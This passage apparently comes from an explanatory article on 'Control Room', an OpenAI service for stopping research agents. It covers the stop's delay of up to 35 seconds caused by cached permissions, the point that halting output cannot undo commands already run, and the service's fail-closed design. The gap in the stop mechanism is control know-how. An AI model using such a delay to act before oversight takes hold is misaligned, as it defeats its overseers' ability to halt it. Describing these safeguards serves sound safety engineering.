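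The stop can take up to 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more in that time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. Blocking further output doesn't undo commands that have already run, so the sandbox still has to limit what commands can do.

Control Room fails closed, so models produce no output for any research job if the service becomes unavailable. Someone who could disable it would halt much of OpenAI's research, but they couldn't use the outage to keep a dangerous job running. This is reasonable for research, where an interruption mostly delays experiments. OpenAI uses separate systems to shut down the models that serve its customers.
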